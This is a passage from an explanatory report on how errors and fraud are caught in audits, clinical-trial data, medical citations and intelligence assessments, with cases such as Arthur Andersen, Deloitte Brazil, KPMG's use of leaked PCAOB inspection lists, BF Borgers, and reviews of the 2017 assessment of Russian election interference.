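The working papers did allow reviewers to reconstruct much of what had happened, more than a year later. From the papers, emails and interviews, they could date the adviser's objections, quote several of them, and establish that the team had followed the standards during its research. But they found gaps:

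- The papers had no notes of a meeting in August 2005 at which EPA managers briefed the inspector general on their own study of the same question.
- EPA's server had kept the adviser's emails for only a limited time, so a full search was impossible.
- The adviser said that a statistician elsewhere in EPA had found "multiple flaws" in the method, but the statistician remembered no details and had no correspondence about it.

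The office has since told staff to document decisions about what to report and to watch more closely any EPA employees on loan to it. A record of each decision to leave something out would have let a reviewer start from the omitted material, as R.K. had to start from the bank statement, but such a record only helps if someone reads it.

Outside inspectors sometimes look at the files of abandoned audits. GAO's *External Peer Review*, part of the previous edition of the Yellow Book, tells them to do so if any such audits fall into their sample, because a file may show that outside pressure ended the work. The rule applies only to audit offices that don't belong to one of the recognised professional bodies. It might have led inspectors to the unissued report, but probably not to the deleted chapter, since that audit ended with a published report.

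### Who checks GAO?

Every office that follows the Yellow Book needs a peer review, in which outside auditors rate its quality control system as pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. Federal auditors are poorly placed to review GAO because GAO may audit them. Ben Nelson, GAO's managing director for quality, told Federal News Network that the review team can't include anyone from an organisation under GAO's purview, and that GAO's foreign counterparts have the right skills. The foreign reviewers judge GAO by American standards rather than their own.

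The team that reported in September 2023 came from the national audit offices of Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden. It gave GAO a pass for calendar year 2022. The team interviewed staff and managers, tested whether people followed the quality rules, and examined the files of 24 performance audits and three financial audits. For three more performance audits, it also examined the evidence behind the key findings. The sample was small, since GAO issued 694 audit products that year. The reviewers picked it by judgment, to cover different subjects and levels of risk, so nobody can project an error rate from it.

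Their report gives no error rate and no count of the links they opened or the sentences that failed, because they were judging whether GAO had a sound system and followed it. None of their three suggestions concerned indexing or referencing. One was to tell Congress more about requests that GAO had accepted but not yet started. Another was to keep making clear which standard GAO holds an agency to in each report and how related reports fit together.

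The third concerned the roles of senior staff in the audit of the whole US government's accounts. At GAO, the executive who directs an audit usually signs the report, and a second executive reviews the main judgments. In this audit, GAO's chief accountant both reviewed the judgments and signed the report. The visitors found that the people involved understood their roles, and suggested only that GAO better document the roles and the reasons for them. The arrangement is still odd, given how carefully GAO separates its referencers from its authors.

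GAO says these inspections take place every three years. But the 2023 team closed seven suggestions left over from the 2013 and 2016 reviews, and it seems to have regarded the 2016 review as the last one before its own, which would make the gap six years. On a three-year cycle, the next review would cover 2025 and its report would be due in 2026.

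## How many errors does checking against the evidence find?

Neither GAO's foreign reviewers nor the EPA office counted the errors that referencers miss, but researchers have counted errors in other kinds of checking, mainly in audit working papers, clinical trials and medical journals.

To calculate a checker's detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors the draft contained. A referencer who corrects 12 errors has done very well if the draft had 13 and badly if it had 60. To establish or estimate that number, researchers can plant errors, have two people check the same material separately, or compare the result with a better record. Some studies do none of these and report only how much the checkers changed.

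### Planted errors in working papers

In the audit experiments, researchers write working papers containing deliberate errors and ask auditors to review them. Reviewers have rarely found more than half of the errors. They may do better on a real audit, where they know the client and can question the preparer. But people who know that a researcher is testing them probably read more suspiciously than a manager who has several other files to sign before a deadline.

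The researchers usually sort errors into mechanical and conceptual ones. If R.K. had written the total of the outstanding cheques as $71,520 instead of $71,250, that would be a mechanical error, which a reviewer could find by adding up the column. Checking only the cheques on the company's own list was a conceptual error, which adding up the column would not reveal.

In 1994 Ramsay compared audit seniors, who supervise the junior staff, with the managers above them. Managers were better at finding conceptual errors, and seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. A later experiment found a similar pattern between junior staff and seniors, with junior staff better at finding mechanical errors and worse at finding conceptual ones. Experienced reviewers seem to pay more attention to the argument than to the arithmetic.

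This affects how much a second reviewer adds. Two reviewers who each find half the errors will together find three-quarters if their misses are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same ones. In the later experiment, a junior paired with a senior did better than two people of the same rank. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, similarly found that seniors and managers who worked in the industry they specialised in did not duplicate each other. But the study formed its teams by combining the answers of people who had worked alone. On a real audit, a manager may read a working paper less carefully because a senior has already signed it.

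Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, compared two ways of reviewing working papers. Professional advice at the time was for seniors to look for mechanical errors and managers for conceptual ones, but in many firms everybody looked for everything. Their article for practising accountants, *Workpaper Reviews*, reports that specialised reviews don't make audits more efficient, a disappointing result for firms whose managers spend more than half their time on review. Perhaps managers who are told to leave the totals to someone else ignore wrong totals they would otherwise have corrected.

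Reviewers are also overconfident in their judgments about errors, according to *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005), and seniors are no less overconfident than junior staff. A reviewer's confidence that a file has no errors is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody else should check it.

Carrasco (2016) had some junior auditors prepare basic audit work before they reviewed other people's. These auditors found more of the planted mechanical errors than juniors who only reviewed.

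Knowing the preparer is less clearly an advantage. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors tailor their working papers to the person who will review them, but reviewers were less aware that their own juniors did the same. If M.O. always asks about deposits in transit, R.K. will learn to document those carefully, and M.O. may assume the rest of the file is just as good. Familiarity could also help, since a manager who knows that a junior rushes the last few papers can check those more closely.

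### One cancer trial, checked twice

In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy information from patients' records onto forms for the people running the trial. Source data verification means comparing the forms with the records, and the monitors who do it usually travel to each hospital. Many trials have verified every item. On-site monitoring built around this work accounts for up to a quarter of a trial's cost, according to Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*.

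*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) examines what this spending achieves, using a British trial that recruited 533 patients with advanced cancer at 75 centres. The trial had collected its data in the usual way. In 2006 and 2007, a separate team of monitors checked the important items for every patient against hospital records and entered the results in a new database. The researchers could then compare the two databases and run the same analysis on each.

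| Item | Only the monitors had it | Only the original data had it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 29 | 0 |
| CT scans | 125 | 35 |
| Serious adverse events (grave medical problems during the trial) | 36 | 29 |
| Patients who should not have been in the trial | 0 | 4 |

The right-hand column comes closest to measuring what full checking misses. The original data contained 495 scans, and the monitors found 460, or 93 per cent. They did much worse on eligibility. Three of the four ineligible patients had their first scan outside the permitted 30 days, and the fourth had a different kind of cancer. The researchers suspect that the monitors lacked the clinical knowledge to notice, but by then could only speculate.

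The monitors' dates of death also differed from the original data for 13 patients. In two of these cases the day and month matched but the year was wrong, an easy mistake to make when copying a date.

None of this changed the main result. In both databases, the death rate in the control group was 1.18 times the rate in the experimental treatment group, and the statistical tests gave nearly the same results. The copying errors were spread evenly across the two groups, so they roughly cancelled out.

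One secondary result did change. On the original data, the odds that a patient's tumours had shrunk or disappeared were 2.45 times as high with the experimental treatment, and on the monitors' data they were 1.67 times as high. Most of the difference came from the two databases containing different scans. The monitors' figure isn't clearly the better one, because they had missed some scans themselves and may not have been qualified to interpret the others.

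The researchers then obtained dates of death from the national register. The register differed from the monitors' findings for 53 patients, a tenth of the total, even though the monitors had checked every one. Using the register cost about £2,000, while the researchers estimated that sending monitors to check the deaths alone would cost about £21,400, assuming two hours per patient. Where a good independent record exists, it is a better check than sending monitors.

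Random errors are tolerable in a clinical trial because its conclusions are averages over hundreds of patients, but if one sentence in a government report on 480 bridges gives the wrong number of inspections, no other sentence compensates for it.

### How much does full checking change?

Sheetz and colleagues looked at 1,168 completed trials run by 53 companies and other sponsors. After hospital staff entered the data, all the methods of cleaning it together led to changes in only 3.7 per cent of items. Monitors comparing forms with records led to changes in 1.1 per cent of items in the typical trial, and 2.7 per cent in cancer trials. Automatic queries, which software raises when a value looks impossible, led to changes in 1.4 per cent.

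The researchers concluded that full verification has a negligible effect on data quality. The figures are consistent with that, but 1.1 per cent measures what the monitors changed and gives little indication of how many errors they overlooked. The researchers also couldn't separate vital items, such as a death, from trivial ones, and they had to infer from timing which corrections the monitors had caused. Most of them worked for drug companies, which pay for the monitoring, and the other three worked for Medidata, which sells software for running trials. These ties are a reason to want the same result from someone else, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

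Other studies have found similarly small effects. *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues, 2015) examined three large trials that used both complete and partial checking. Complete checking lowered the error rate by only 0.26 percentage points. In ICON6, another cancer trial, monitors spent 594 working days visiting 63 centres and raised 3,253 queries. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that separate quality control found errors in 0.47 per cent of the key data and 0.18 per cent of the supporting data. Of the 36 errors in the key data, 30 concerned the reporting of serious adverse events.

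Regulators have moved away from checking everything. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that monitoring should concentrate on the data and processes most critical to a trial (quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality*, 2014). The FDA thought this was more likely to protect patients than routine visits to every site and complete verification.

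Under this approach, the trial's staff look at all the data centrally and send monitors where something seems odd, such as a hospital that reports hardly any side effects. Central checks sometimes work better than visits. Tudur Smith and colleagues mention a stroke trial in which central checks first exposed one site's invented data on 438 patients, after visits had failed to. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* reviews methods for choosing which sites to visit. In tests on real data, one method flagged the fraudulent centre every time under several settings, with a median false-alarm rate below 10 per cent.

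The case for sampling by risk is good but incomplete. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024), a review of 28 articles, found no absolute measure of how accurate the checking is. The review warns against cutting back without knowing how many serious errors the remaining checks would miss. Tudur Smith's comparison shows why that number is hard to establish, since neither of the two databases was entirely right.

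### One citation in six

Summarising somebody else's article in a sentence is harder than copying a date onto a form, and authors make many more mistakes doing it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared what medical articles said about the works they cited with the works themselves. The studies covered about 32,000 "quotations", meaning any claims that an author attributes to a source, whether or not they use the source's words.

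Of these, 16.9 per cent were wrong and 8.0 per cent had a major error, usually meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one of the earliest studies, authors wrote that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact "immediate memory span", and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. One minor error was a reference to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

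These authors were mostly writing for peer-reviewed journals and had no obvious reason to misreport their sources deliberately. Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors and reviewers spot-check citations, which suggests that few do so now. The 16.9 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often conscientious authors misreport a source when nobody checks, though a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 per cent. Articles in more influential journals were only slightly more accurate.

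*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a much higher figure of 25.4 per cent. Most of the fall comes from dividing errors by the number of quotations instead of the number of cited works. If an article cites the same work three times and misreports it once, the error rate is one in three by quotations but one in one by works. The 2025 analysis estimated the number of quotations where a study hadn't counted them. Applied to the studies in the 2015 analysis, the new method gives 17.0 per cent. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction for original research articles and arrived at 14.5 per cent.

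Accuracy has not improved since researchers first measured it in the 1980s, although journals have published many articles about the problem. Baethge and Jergas note that AI could introduce new errors or help find them, and that their estimate may be one of the last that AI has hardly affected.

### Do two checkers reach the same verdict?

A detection rate depends on agreement about what counts as an error, and for citations raters mostly agree. Seven of the studies reported agreement between two raters on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the average was 0.73.

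People agree much less when they judge whether a whole report is well reasoned. ODNI uses a detailed scoring guide to evaluate intelligence products against the standards in ICD 203. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) gave a slightly simplified version of the guide to 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays. After two hours of training, each person scored the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems.

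On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between individual raters was 0.37, which researchers conventionally call poor. Averaging the scores of three raters raised the reliability to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. The raters had particular trouble agreeing on the use of charts and maps. Dropping that criterion raised the three-rater reliability to 0.76, about the same as doubling the number of raters to six.

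The raters complained that the guide rewarded "box-ticking". Reports could earn marks for putting evidence and judgment under separate headings, even if the evidence was weak, and one rater recalled a report that scored very well without answering the question. Another pointed out that a report could get a "fair" for giving a probability with no explanation and a lower rating for giving a bad one, which would give an analyst who knew this a reason to explain less.

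The raters were not intelligence officers. ODNI's evaluators may be more consistent, but they also have harder material to judge, because real problems don't come with all the relevant facts. In the Admiralty Code experiments, trained officers disagreed about as much as these raters did when judging how credible a report was. The 0.90 for 15 raters measures only consistency, so all 15 could still overrate the same tidy report.

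### What gets caught and what gets through

Checkers do best when they can compare a specific statement with its source. They can see that a total is wrong or that an article never mentions the disease the statement is about, and two checkers will usually agree. They miss some errors, but checking is still worthwhile because about one in twelve citations in medical articles has no real support. For plain arithmetic, a junior auditor who has done the same task may be a better checker than a manager.

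Errors of reasoning are harder to find because the figures can all match. Sheetz and colleagues collected 1,376 serious findings from drug companies' audits of their own trials. Only 11 per cent related to comparing forms with records, while 39 per cent related to whether the records themselves were adequate and showed that staff had followed the trial's rules, and 28 per cent to how well the doctor in charge had supervised the work. None of the 174 findings about ethics and patients' consent related to comparing forms with records; a form can match the hospital file even if the patient never properly agreed to take part.

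The article also contains a small example of the problem. It says that less than 1 per cent of the findings related to verification were critical, but its table lists 157 such findings and its text says that nine were critical, which is nearly 6 per cent. The lower figure, given as 0.65 per cent in the results, comes from dividing nine by all 1,376 findings. A checker who looked only for that figure in the results would have found it and passed the sentence.

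Checkers can find omissions only if they start from the evidence rather than the report. A monitor who reads the hospital file may find a side effect that nobody put on the form, much as R.K. could have found cheque 4424 on the bank statement. In the typical trial that Sheetz and colleagues examined, hospitals recorded 11.8 per cent of all adverse events within a week after a monitor checked the relevant visit. For serious events the figure was 3.6 per cent. Some events would have been recorded anyway, for example because a laboratory result arrived late, so the monitors' contribution was smaller than these figures.

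Checking citations doesn't reveal what an author left out, because it starts from the references the author included. None of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas combined looked for places where a citation was missing.

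## How have documented reports been falsified or disputed?

The mistakes in those studies were mostly honest, and the checkers could assume that a hospital file or a cited article was what it seemed to be. That assumption fails if somebody has tampered with the evidence. Staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed documents. Auditors at Deloitte's Brazilian firm and at KPMG improved working papers after the audit, and staff at BF Borgers filed papers for work that nobody had done. A report can also fail if its documents are real but don't support its conclusion. Critics say this about one judgment in a US intelligence assessment of January 2017.

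### Documents that no longer exist

The Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) concerns the destruction of documents at Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron. In 2001, as Enron's financial difficulties were becoming public, Andersen's managers repeatedly told staff to follow the firm's document retention policy strictly, which meant immediately destroying anything the policy marked for destruction. Quimbee's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, a summary for law students, describes the result as the "substantial destruction of paper and electronic documents". According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, the firm knew by then that the SEC was about to investigate and would want the documents. Andersen made the destruction public in January 2002.

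Prosecutors argued that Andersen used the policy as a cover for keeping documents from the SEC, to protect itself and its largest client, according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Arthur Andersen, LLP*. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2004, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it on 31 May 2005. K&L Gates' *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the justices' objection that the trial judge's instructions to the jury "failed to convey the requisite consciousness of wrongdoing". The Court did not dispute that Andersen's staff destroyed the documents, but its ruling leaves open whether their managers committed a crime.

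Destroying documents can matter even if every statement in the surviving file is true. A file whose old drafts were discarded in a routine clear-out looks the same as one whose drafts were discarded the week before an investigation. A reviewer will notice a missing memo if a working paper refers to it, but will see no sign of a missing email that no working paper mentions. In this case, the timing and the instructions were suspicious, but someone who read only the working papers would have seen neither.

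### Working papers improved after the audit

According to the PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions* (2016), the Brazilian member of the Deloitte network, Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu Auditores Independentes, issued materially false audit reports. It then altered documents and gave false testimony to cover this up. The order censured the firm and temporarily barred it from accepting certain new clients. The firm paid $8 million, the PCAOB's largest penalty up to then. Davis Polk's *PCAOB Enforcement Milestone*, a law firm's note, adds that the firm was charged with knowingly issuing the false reports, which covered the airline Gol's 2010 accounts and its internal controls. Deloitte Brazil admitted that it had broken quality control standards and failed to cooperate with an inspection and an investigation.

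The published report, the papers behind it, and what people told investigators about the papers were therefore all false. According to *Deloitte's Brazil Firm Covered Up a Couple of Bad Audits*, an account of the order by the accounting news site Going Concern, staff altered the papers first. When the PCAOB opened an informal inquiry into the Gol audit, people at the firm, including senior partners, obstructed the inquiry, and during the formal investigation they lied about the alterations. The firm eventually investigated itself and found that staff had improperly altered 56 papers from the 2010 audit and 14 from reviews of Gol's quarterly results.

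Internal review offered little protection because the reviewers were involved. The partner in charge of the Gol audit had also led the firm's audit practice. The PCAOB permanently barred him from working for the firms it regulates, according to its *Attachment to Press Release* (2016). He was one of 12 people it sanctioned that day, none of whom admitted or denied the allegations. The following March, the PCAOB (2017) found that the firm's former chairman had contributed to the firm's failure to cooperate and that its former chief executive had refused to cooperate.

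KPMG's staff cheated in a different way, by finding out which files the inspectors would open. The PCAOB inspects only some of a large firm's audits each year. In its order against one of the KPMG partners involved, the SEC found that KPMG hired a PCAOB employee in 2015 and that he took confidential inspection documents on his last day at the PCAOB. Another PCAOB official moved to KPMG, and a third leaked information while seeking a job there. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* reports charges against these three and three former partners from KPMG's national office, and dates the misconduct from 2015 to February 2017.

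KPMG's national office had a leaked list of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2016, and it revised those files after the firm had issued its reports. An SEC enforcement official quoted in Accounting Today said that inspectors had found a high rate of deficiencies in earlier years and that the KPMG officials wanted to improve the results. The leak ended when someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm admitted the conduct and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The SEC also found that many KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams.

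The revised papers may have been accurate, if the auditors had done the work but recorded it badly. They were still misleading as a sample, because inspectors open a few dozen files to learn what the others are like. Once the firm knows which files they will open, inspectors learn only how well it can prepare a file for inspection.

When auditors add to a working paper late and do so honestly, they record the date, a name and the reason, but the altered papers in the Gol and KPMG files looked like originals. To detect such a change, an inspector needs an earlier copy, an edit log that the auditors can't alter, or a witness. Checking the paper against the published report won't help, because somebody has edited the paper to agree with the report.

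### Working papers with no work behind them

BF Borgers was a small American audit firm with many listed clients for its size. In May 2024, the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud. The SEC found that staff, on his instructions, had copied working papers from earlier jobs for the same clients and passed them off as new, changing only the relevant dates. According to the legal website Securities Lawyer 101, these were the balance sheet date and the date when staff completed the paper.

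Suppose R.K.'s firm had done the same with her cash papers at the end of 2026. Cheque 4417 would still be on the list of outstanding cheques, although the bank had paid it in January 2026. Every tick mark would refer to work she had done a year earlier. The paper would be neat, indexed and signed, and an experienced auditor could follow it easily. Anyone who compared it with the new bank confirmation or the previous year's file would quickly see the problem.

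Working papers at the audit firm BF Borgers recorded planning meetings that hadn't happened. The SEC found that the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, held none for any of its engagements, the legal publisher Mondaq reports. The papers also falsely showed that he and a separate quality reviewer had approved the work. Debevoise (2024), a law firm, notes that one staff member applied the sign-offs of the partner, the quality reviewer and the staff auditor within seconds of one another, and Mondaq adds that this person used several usernames.

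The time of each sign-off is good evidence because a person can't review an audit in seconds. The forgers changed the dates but evidently didn't think about the times. Handwritten initials on paper would not have shown the times.

The scale was also much larger than at Deloitte Brazil. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients included the firm's audits or reviews in their public filings, and the SEC found that at least three-quarters of these filings relied on work that didn't meet PCAOB standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accept a permanent ban. Investors who read those filings saw an ordinary auditor's report and couldn't have known from it that the audit file was a copy.

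### Real evidence and a disputed conclusion

On 6 December 2016 President Obama asked the US intelligence agencies for a report on Russian interference in that year's presidential election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wrote several versions. The most secret was dated 30 December, and the public one came out on 6 January 2017. Greenewald (2017) reproduces the agencies' statement that they had not assessed whether Russia affected the election's outcome.

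The assessment attributed three aims to President Vladimir Putin: to undermine faith in American democracy, to damage Hillary Clinton, and to help Donald Trump win. The dispute is mostly about the third. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in the judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Trump, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

Three groups of reviewers have since compared it with the evidence:

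- The Senate's intelligence committee published the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* in 2020, after a bipartisan inquiry. Staff read the documents behind the footnotes and held 25 interviews and hearings with more than 40 intelligence officers.
- The CIA's own analysts wrote the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) for the agency's director, John Ratcliffe. The other agencies did not take part.
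- Republican staff wrote the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025). They began in 2017 and finished in September 2020, and the report then stayed at the CIA until the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, declassified it in July 2025.

| Question | Senate Intelligence Committee | CIA reviewers | House Intelligence Committee majority staff |
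|---|---|---|---|
| Was the assessment sound overall? | Yes, with no significant problems of method | "Defensible", and much of the sourcing was strong | Most judgments were sound |
| Did "aspired" deserve high confidence? | High and moderate were both reasonable | No, moderate fitted the standards better | The judgment broke six analytic standards |
| Was the main secret report good evidence? | Doubts about particular sources undermined no finding | Credible, but the authors should have explained its uncertainty better | Substandard, with the key words unclear and unverifiable |
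| Did the authors treat contrary reports fairly? | The assessment properly represented the intelligence collected | They left some out | They ignored some or quoted them selectively |

**What the key words mean.** The judgment relied on part of one sentence in one CIA report. *Tulsi Gabbard and John Ratcliffe Reveal Putin "Was Counting on" a Trump*, a post on emptywheel, a blog critical of the House report, quotes the sentence. The sentence says Putin decided to leak Democratic Party emails after concluding that Clinton had the better chance of winning. It then mentions Trump, "whose victory Putin was counting on", and says Trump probably couldn't win convincingly.

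The CIA and FBI took "counting on" to mean that Putin wanted Trump to win. The House staff suggested it could instead mean that Putin expected Trump to win, or that he was counting on Trump's victory at the Republican convention in July. The blog replies that hardly anyone expected Trump to win the election at that point. The "expected" reading also fits badly with the rest of the sentence, in which Putin thinks Clinton is ahead. The convention reading is harder to dismiss, because WikiLeaks began publishing the emails on 22 July, the day after the convention ended, and Putin must have made his decision earlier.

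CIA reviewers quote a senior operations officer who said that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the report had reproduced the words accurately and that its interpretation was the one most consistent with that intelligence. This is the best evidence on the point, but nobody outside government can check it.

The House staff also objected to the sourcing. According to Fox News, they found that John Brennan, then the CIA's director, had ordered the publication of 15 previously unpublished reports after the election. Twelve were unremarkable, according to emptywheel (2025). The other three contained information that was "unclear, of uncertain origin, potentially biased, or implausible", and the staff said that the assessment presented them as reliable. They also questioned whether analysts had allowed for the human source's motives, his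 closeness to Putin and any bias against Trump, according to CBS News.

The CIA's reviewers did not dispute the report's quality or credibility. They criticised the assessment's authors for saying too little about how the source had learned of Putin's intentions, given how much depended on it. Readers did get some warning. Even Sperry (2025), who is hostile to the assessment, reports in *How Obama Admin Turned 'Unverifiable' Report Into Russiagate Dynamite* that it described the way the information was obtained as "not explicitly clear". A source descriptor next to the judgment would have made this warning harder to miss.

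**How many sources "high confidence" needs.** The assessment cited 173 reports from the three agencies and 74 public sources. An annex explained that high confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources. The first draft put all three of Putin's aims into a single finding with a single confidence level. At the coordination meeting on 19 December, nobody objected to high confidence for the first two aims, because the evidence for them was strong and varied. NSA analysts and a few others objected to it for the third, and the authors moved that aim into its own sentence. The CIA's reviewers thought it then "struggled to stand on its own".

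Without the one secret report, the judgment rested on public statements by Russian officials and state media, and on most analysts' inference that in a two-person race, harming one candidate helps the other. The reviewers called this inference plausible but said it was not a fact drawn from several streams of reporting. Two leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia had raised a similar objection with Brennan on 30 December and wanted the judgment removed.

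The Senate committee counted the evidence more generously. It listed public comments by Russian leaders, state media reports and specific intelligence as three kinds of evidence for Putin's preference, and concluded that both sides of the confidence dispute had justified their positions reasonably. Much of the disagreement between the committee and the CIA is therefore about whether public behaviour counts as a separate source for a private intention. Public behaviour is evidence, but a government that expects Clinton to win might attack her to weaken her presidency, whatever it thinks of her opponent. The case for moderate confidence therefore looks stronger under the annex's definition, though moderate confidence still means that the judgment is credible and plausible.

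The CIA's reviewers found that the assessment cited part of a credible report because it supported the first two aims, but omitted information in the same report that conflicted with the third. A few other credible reports, which the assessment didn't cite, also suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The reviewers thought the assessment could have mentioned this material and still reached the same conclusion, with a stronger argument.

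The Senate committee's method made an omission like this difficult to see. Its staff reviewed the finished intelligence that the assessment used, so they mostly started from the assessment's references. They did find problems with some of these. One footnote cited a document missing from both sets of supporting material, and another cited an email whose attachment nobody had printed. Several older FBI reports consisted mainly of blank pages. The committee recorded that it couldn't verify these passages, but did not call them false. On one subject it started from the archive instead. It asked the CIA to search for old papers on Soviet influence campaigns, and the search produced a series from 1981 to 1991, none of which the assessment had cited.

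Christopher Steele, a former foreign intelligence officer who ran a private firm, had given the FBI unverified reports about Trump and Russia, now known as the Steele dossier. The FBI wanted them in the main text of the agencies' assessment, and CIA analysts objected. One told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they "had a bitter argument with the FBI to put it in an annex". The agencies eventually attached a two-page summary of the reports to the most secret version, with a disclaimer that they hadn't used the reports to reach their conclusions.

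The Senate committee accepted this and found that the body of the assessment did not include Steele's material. The CIA's reviewers found that the main text did refer to the annex, in the fourth bullet point supporting "aspired", and that this made unsubstantiated claims look like evidence. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, had told the senators that he didn't think any *footnote* mentioned the dossier, which may be true even if a bullet point referred to the annex. The committee's broader finding is hard to reconcile with the CIA's, but anyone with access to the document could check by reading one page. The annex omitted who had paid for Steele's work, and the senators found no evidence that the analysts knew of its political origin.

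The schedule offers an ordinary explanation for most of these faults. The CIA had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to agree it with other agencies. Most contributors first saw the key report at the meeting on 19 December, where they went through the draft line by line. Later reviewers had to carry paper copies between buildings. The CIA's reviewers thought these conditions probably led people to concentrate on precise wording and sourcing rather than the larger argument. The House staff also criticised the rush to publish before Trump took office, and the Senate committee accepted that lack of time was one reason nobody had formally tested competing explanations. But every witness the committee interviewed denied any political pressure over the findings.

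Politicians have drawn stronger conclusions than the reviewers did. The ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), which announced the House report, accused the Obama administration of manufacturing an assessment it knew was false. But the House staff had concluded that most of the judgments were sound, as Pentchoukov (2025) reports. The *Statement of Vice Chairman Warner on DNI Gabbard's Release* (2025), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, called the report partisan. Two former CIA officials who led the work told the Washington Post they stood by their sourcing and analysis, according to the Daily Herald.

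Readers have similar grounds for caution about the CIA's review. Ratcliffe, the director who ordered it, had been a vocal supporter of Trump in Congress (Stars and Stripes, 2025), although the CIA (2025) says that career professionals did the work. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accuses him of encouraging the rewriting of history. The CIA normally reviews its controversial work soon afterwards, but officers told the reviewers that nobody had done so in 2017 because the subject was considered too politically sensitive. The agency's first internal review therefore came eight years late.

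## What has kept auditors and analysts honest?

Auditors at Deloitte Brazil and KPMG cheated even though they had reviewers, a duty to keep their files intact and licences they could lose. People usually credit those safeguards with keeping auditors honest, along with outside inspection, readers who can open the sources, and the work it takes to forge a convincing file. The safeguards may still have deterred other frauds, which nobody can count. These cases and some research on audits allow a rough test of each safeguard.

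### Readers and colleagues

The possibility that a reader will check the source is not enough to keep writers accurate. About one citation in six in medical journals misreports its source, even though anyone with access to a library can look up the cited article. Writers probably assume, correctly, that hardly anyone will look.

Access to sources is more useful to people whose job is to check them than to other readers. The Senate staff who studied the 2017 assessment of Russian interference found a missing document and blank pages because they went through the material behind its footnotes, which a busy official is unlikely to do.

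A checker from outside the team, such as a GAO referencer, has the job of finding errors, though reviewers in experiments rarely found more than half of the planted ones. Checkers are much less effective against people who have power over them. The EPA report that was never published had passed its referencing, and BF Borgers faked the independent review.

### From peer review to public inspection

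Before 2002, the outside check on American audit firms was peer review. Under a programme that the accountants' professional body set up in 1977, firms with listed clients reviewed one another's quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board funded by the profession supervised the reviews. The reviewers knew the work well, but the largest firms could only sensibly be reviewed by each other, and each knew that the others would later review it. Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review around the end of 2001, after Enron had collapsed.

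The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the PCAOB the job of inspecting audit firms. Its main income is a fee on listed companies and brokers, according to SEC (2026), so it doesn't depend on money from the firms it inspects. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years, and it must by law publish a report on each inspection.

The reports don't name the clients, so a shareholder can't learn from them whether inspectors found fault with the audit of a particular company. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

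The profession still runs peer review for auditors of private companies. Experts who rechecked some of those audits found serious failings in one in four. This is some evidence that peer reviewers are too lenient, though the sample may not have been typical.

### How inspectors choose files

In 2024, inspectors looked at parts of just over 800 audits at 171 firms, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). At the firms they visit every year, they picked roughly three-quarters of the audits by risk, considering the client's industry and size, economic trends and earlier inspection results. That year they were particularly interested in regional banks, companies involved in mergers, and companies with large holdings of digital assets. They chose most of the rest at random. A small team picked about one audit in twenty to study a particular issue, such as how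 auditors assess a client's use of AI.

In each audit, the inspectors choose "focus areas", read the working papers on them and interview the team. They mostly choose difficult areas, such as revenue, but add a few routine ones and vary these from year to year, because auditors might put less effort into an area that is never inspected. In 2024 they found deficiencies in 10 per cent of the less usual areas.

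The firm has no say in these choices. KPMG's use of a leaked inspection list shows how much a firm gains by knowing them in advance.

### The latest deficiency rates

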